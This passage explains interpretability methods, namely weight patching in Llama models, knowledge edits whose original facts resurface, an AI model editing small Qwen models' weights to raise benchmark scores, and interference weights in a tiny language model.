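Copying weights between models can sometimes make that distinction. Suppose a base model has the relay head from the example above, but its recall head hasn't learned any capitals. A trained version of the model has the same relay head and a recall head that has learned them. Copying the recall head's value and output weights from the trained model into the base model makes the base model produce "Paris". Copying the relay head's weights does nothing, because the base model's relay head can already copy cities but has no city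 to copy. Copying the relay head's activation from the trained model, however, would also produce "Paris". If copying a component's activation helps but copying its weights doesn't, the component is probably passing on something that another component computed.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun and colleagues apply this idea to instruction following in three pairs of Llama models, each with a base model and an instruction-tuned one. The tasks included writing without commas and writing entirely in capital letters. Long answers are hard to score after every transplant, so they used an internal measure. They found a direction associated with following the instruction by averaging the difference between the tuned model's residual stream with and without it. They took this direction from the layer where adding it to the base model did most to restore the behaviour. This was layer 17 of 28 in the 3-billion-parameter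 model, 20 of 32 in the 8-billion one and 27 of 40 in the 13-billion one.

If S is the similarity between a model's state at that layer and this direction, the score for a component is the average over prompts of

(S_patched − S_base) / (S_tuned − S_base)

A score of 0 means that transplanting the component's weights had no effect, and a score of 1 means that it closed the whole gap between the two models. Sun and colleagues also computed this score after copying activations instead of weights.

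On the capital-letters task, the two scores picked out different components. Copying activations favoured heads in the middle layers, and copying weights favoured MLP units in early layers. Ablating a few of the middle-layer heads badly damaged the behaviour, but transplanting them into the base model restored little of it. The early MLP units passed both tests. Sun and colleagues therefore describe three roles:

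- **Sources** are mostly MLP units in early layers, whose changed weights help to create the instruction signal.
- **Routers** are mostly heads in the middle layers, which collect the signal and pass it on. In the tuned model, the important heads pay more attention to the instruction than the same heads do in the base model.
- **Executors** are mostly MLP units after the chosen layer, which turn the signal into output.

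A component in an early layer could still be a relay for an even earlier one. Sun and colleagues count a component as a source only if transplanting its weights restores the signal and its weight changes also support what a later component needs. As a check, they traced backwards from each of the 20 most important heads to the 200 MLP units that best supported it. On average, about 35% of these units were among those that Weight Patching had selected directly.

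Several features of the method limit what we can conclude from this about heads. Weight Patching doesn't copy value weights, so it may make heads look more like routers than they are. Testing every MLP unit exactly was too slow, so the rankings of units come from a gradient-based approximation. The approximation agreed with the exact method on 80% of the top units in the smallest model, but on only 53% and 49% in the two larger models.

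The "source" that Weight Patching finds is also only where training made a difference, which isn't always where the model implements the whole function. If the base model already had the recall head and training added only the relay head, transplanting the relay head would supply the missing behaviour, and the method would identify it as the source. If training had changed both heads, transplanting either one alone might do nothing.

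### Facts that return after an edit

An edit can change a model's answer and still leave the old answer available through another route. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited facts in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One edit replaced Joe Biden with Donald Trump as president of the United States. The edited model gave the new answer to the ordinary prompt, but returned to the old one when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came first.

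Two of the editing methods, PMET and AlphaEdit, succeeded on 95% and 100% of ordinary prompts in Llama 3 8B. When a Wikipedia summary of the old answer preceded the prompt, the edited models returned to the old answer in 70% and 73% of cases. These rates don't apply to edits in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from facts whose old answers came back after at least one of three editing methods.

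They then looked for the components responsible and found that some heads in later layers wrote vectors that promoted the old answer at the last position. When they zeroed the heads that promoted it most strongly, its probability fell by 16 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model and editing method. In Llama 3 8B edited with ROME, it fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, while the new answer rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. The old answer was still more likely than the new one on average in every model, so these heads explain only part of its return.

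Xie and colleagues also split the heads' output matrices (W_O) into singular directions. Removing the 10% of directions that contributed most to the old answer lowered its probability by 8 to 13 points. In one head, the top 5% of directions had the old answer among their five highest-scoring tokens in 64% of cases, compared with 5% for the new answer. That comparison is partly circular, because they chose the directions for their effect on the old answer. The directions also depend on the choice of value coordinates, because they come from W_O alone and not from the value-output map.

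Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads encode the original knowledge. However, all three kinds of added text were built from the old answer: a summary of it, a repetition of it and a question containing it. The heads might copy "Joe Biden" from the prompt, as a relay head would, without storing anything about presidents. One could test this by putting a different name in the added text. If the same heads promoted that name, they would be copying it, but the case for stored knowledge would be much stronger if they still promoted "Joe Biden".

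In either case, the original edit is poor evidence of where the behaviour comes from, because it changed the answer to ordinary prompts without removing every way the model could produce the old one.

### When removing a head raises a score

The edits described so far removed or replaced a behaviour, but some edits in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* improved one. The experimenters gave a capable AI model, GPT-6 Astra, the weights of two much smaller Qwen models and asked it to edit the weights directly to improve the models' benchmark scores. Astra couldn't use gradients and could make only 50 requests to run the small model in each search. The table shows four edits to attention heads in the 0.8-billion-parameter model, with scores on questions Astra had not seen.

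| Edit | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero head 6 in layer 15 | GPQA Diamond (science) | 25.25% | 29.67% |
| Zero head 7 in layer 15 | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 34.17% | 35.07% |
| Multiply one write direction of head 7 in layer 15 by −6 | IFEval (following instructions) | 21.40% | 58.12% |
| Halve three heads and reverse one MLP unit's output | SciBench (science problems) | 1.38% | 18.49% |

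If zeroing a head raises a score, the head's output was lowering that score on balance. The head's function need not be to produce errors. It might do something useful on most texts, such as continuing a repeated phrase, that becomes harmful when a small model reasons at length and gets stuck in a loop. Astra edited head 7 for three quite different benchmarks, including SciBench, where it was one of three heads edited. This suggests a general problem with how the model writes long answers rather than a fault in its scientific or general knowledge. When Astra first tested the model on mathematics, 111 of 128 answers reached the length limit.

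The size of the effects matters too. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, the model scored at about chance before the edit, and the improvement is equivalent to about nine of the 198 questions. Astra judged the MMLU-Pro improvement too unreliable and kept the original weights. In the larger Qwen model, it zeroed one head for GPQA Diamond but rejected that edit. It multiplied the same head's output by 2.5 for a coding benchmark, and the model solved only one more of the 65 problems.

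An edit that improves an ability is even weaker evidence about where that ability is located. Astra's best edit for mathematics changed 1,023 weights that determine what one MLP unit in layer 23 writes, and raised accuracy from 8.35% to 37.80%. It made the unit suppress words such as "Wait" and "However" and promote words such as "Therefore". The same edit raised the SciBench score from 1.38% to 21.48%, more than the edit designed for SciBench did. Probably the model could already solve some of these problems and the edit helped it finish its answers, so the gains don't show that this unit does mathematics or science.

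The controls for that edit also show why an effective edit needn't reveal what a component did before:

| Change to the MLP unit | Correct answers out of 48 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Astra's edit | 20 |
| Remove the unit's output | 4 |
| Add a random direction of the same length | 10 |
| Reverse Astra's direction, at half strength | 0 |

Removing the unit's normal output didn't help, which suggests that output wasn't causing the failures. Astra seems instead to have used the unit's activation as a convenient signal for when to write something new. The random direction also did slightly better than no edit, although the experimenters tried only one, on 48 questions.

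Improvements on the practice questions often failed to carry over to new ones. In the larger model, one edit raised accuracy on practice mathematics questions by 29.69 points but lowered test accuracy by 0.35 points, from 97.70%. Astra kept the original weights in 6 of 16 searches. In the smaller model, three searches for a mathematics edit changed the same MLP matrix in different ways and gained 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. Their agreement on the matrix is some evidence that it is a good place to intervene, but weaker evidence that the problem originates there, because the same AI model ran all three searches and might look in the same places each time.

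### Large weights that do little

Edits alone can't establish the fifth premise, and reading the weights may not establish it either. In the example of the two heads, reading the value-output maps would show that only the recall head turns France into Paris. But in a real model, a large connection in the weights may have almost no effect on what the model computes.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied this in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied its weight matrices to get the strength of every direct connection between the model's parts, such as from an input token to the logit of an output token, and called these strengths virtual weights. The residual stream has only 256 dimensions, but it has to carry information about 4,096 tokens and thousands of other features. Their vectors can't all be perpendicular,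 so some connections exist only because two vectors happen to overlap. Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where "E" should follow the token "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions" instead. That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse.

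They use two measures to identify such connections. The *effectiveness* of a virtual weight estimates how far removing it would change the model's output probabilities, measured as a KL divergence. If a is the vector of its contributions to the logits and p is the vector of output probabilities, effectiveness is the average over texts of

½ Var_p(a)

where the variance gives each token's contribution a weight equal to the token's probability. For a connection that adds c to the logit of a single token with probability p, this is ½ c² p(1 − p). Adding 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001 gives about 0.00045. Adding only 0.5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.4 gives 0.03, which is almost 70 times as much. A large connection can therefore do very little if it promotes a token that the rest of the model has already ruled out.

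The *helpfulness* of a virtual weight is the average change in the model's loss from removing it. It is positive if the loss rises, meaning the connection was improving predictions, and negative if the loss falls. Effectiveness has no sign, so a highly effective connection could be helpful or harmful.

The connection from "IN" to "utions" was harmful, and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from the same token. Ranking the connections from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size moved "E" up to second place. Size isn't always misleading, though. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest connections were helpful and promoted Chinese punctuation and characters.

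Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. The most effective ones were overwhelmingly helpful, including those that pass through the heads' value-output maps. Moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful, so effectiveness is a good way to find important connections but not a reliable way to remove all the harmful ones. Computing helpfulness took a lot of compute even for this model, which has one layer and no normalisation. Turner and colleagues don't expect the two measures to scale easily to the largest models.

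This affects the earlier test for copying heads, because each entry in the product of the four matrices is a virtual weight. A large entry doesn't show whether the head ever attends to the input token when the promoted token is plausible. Measuring each entry's effectiveness on real text would help show whether the head does.

One can't test a single entry in the product of a head's value and output weights by editing it alone. In this model, the product for one head has about 16.8 million entries, all computed from 32,768 weights. Weakening one entry with a rank-one edit therefore changes many others, and any of these changes could be responsible if the model's behaviour changes.
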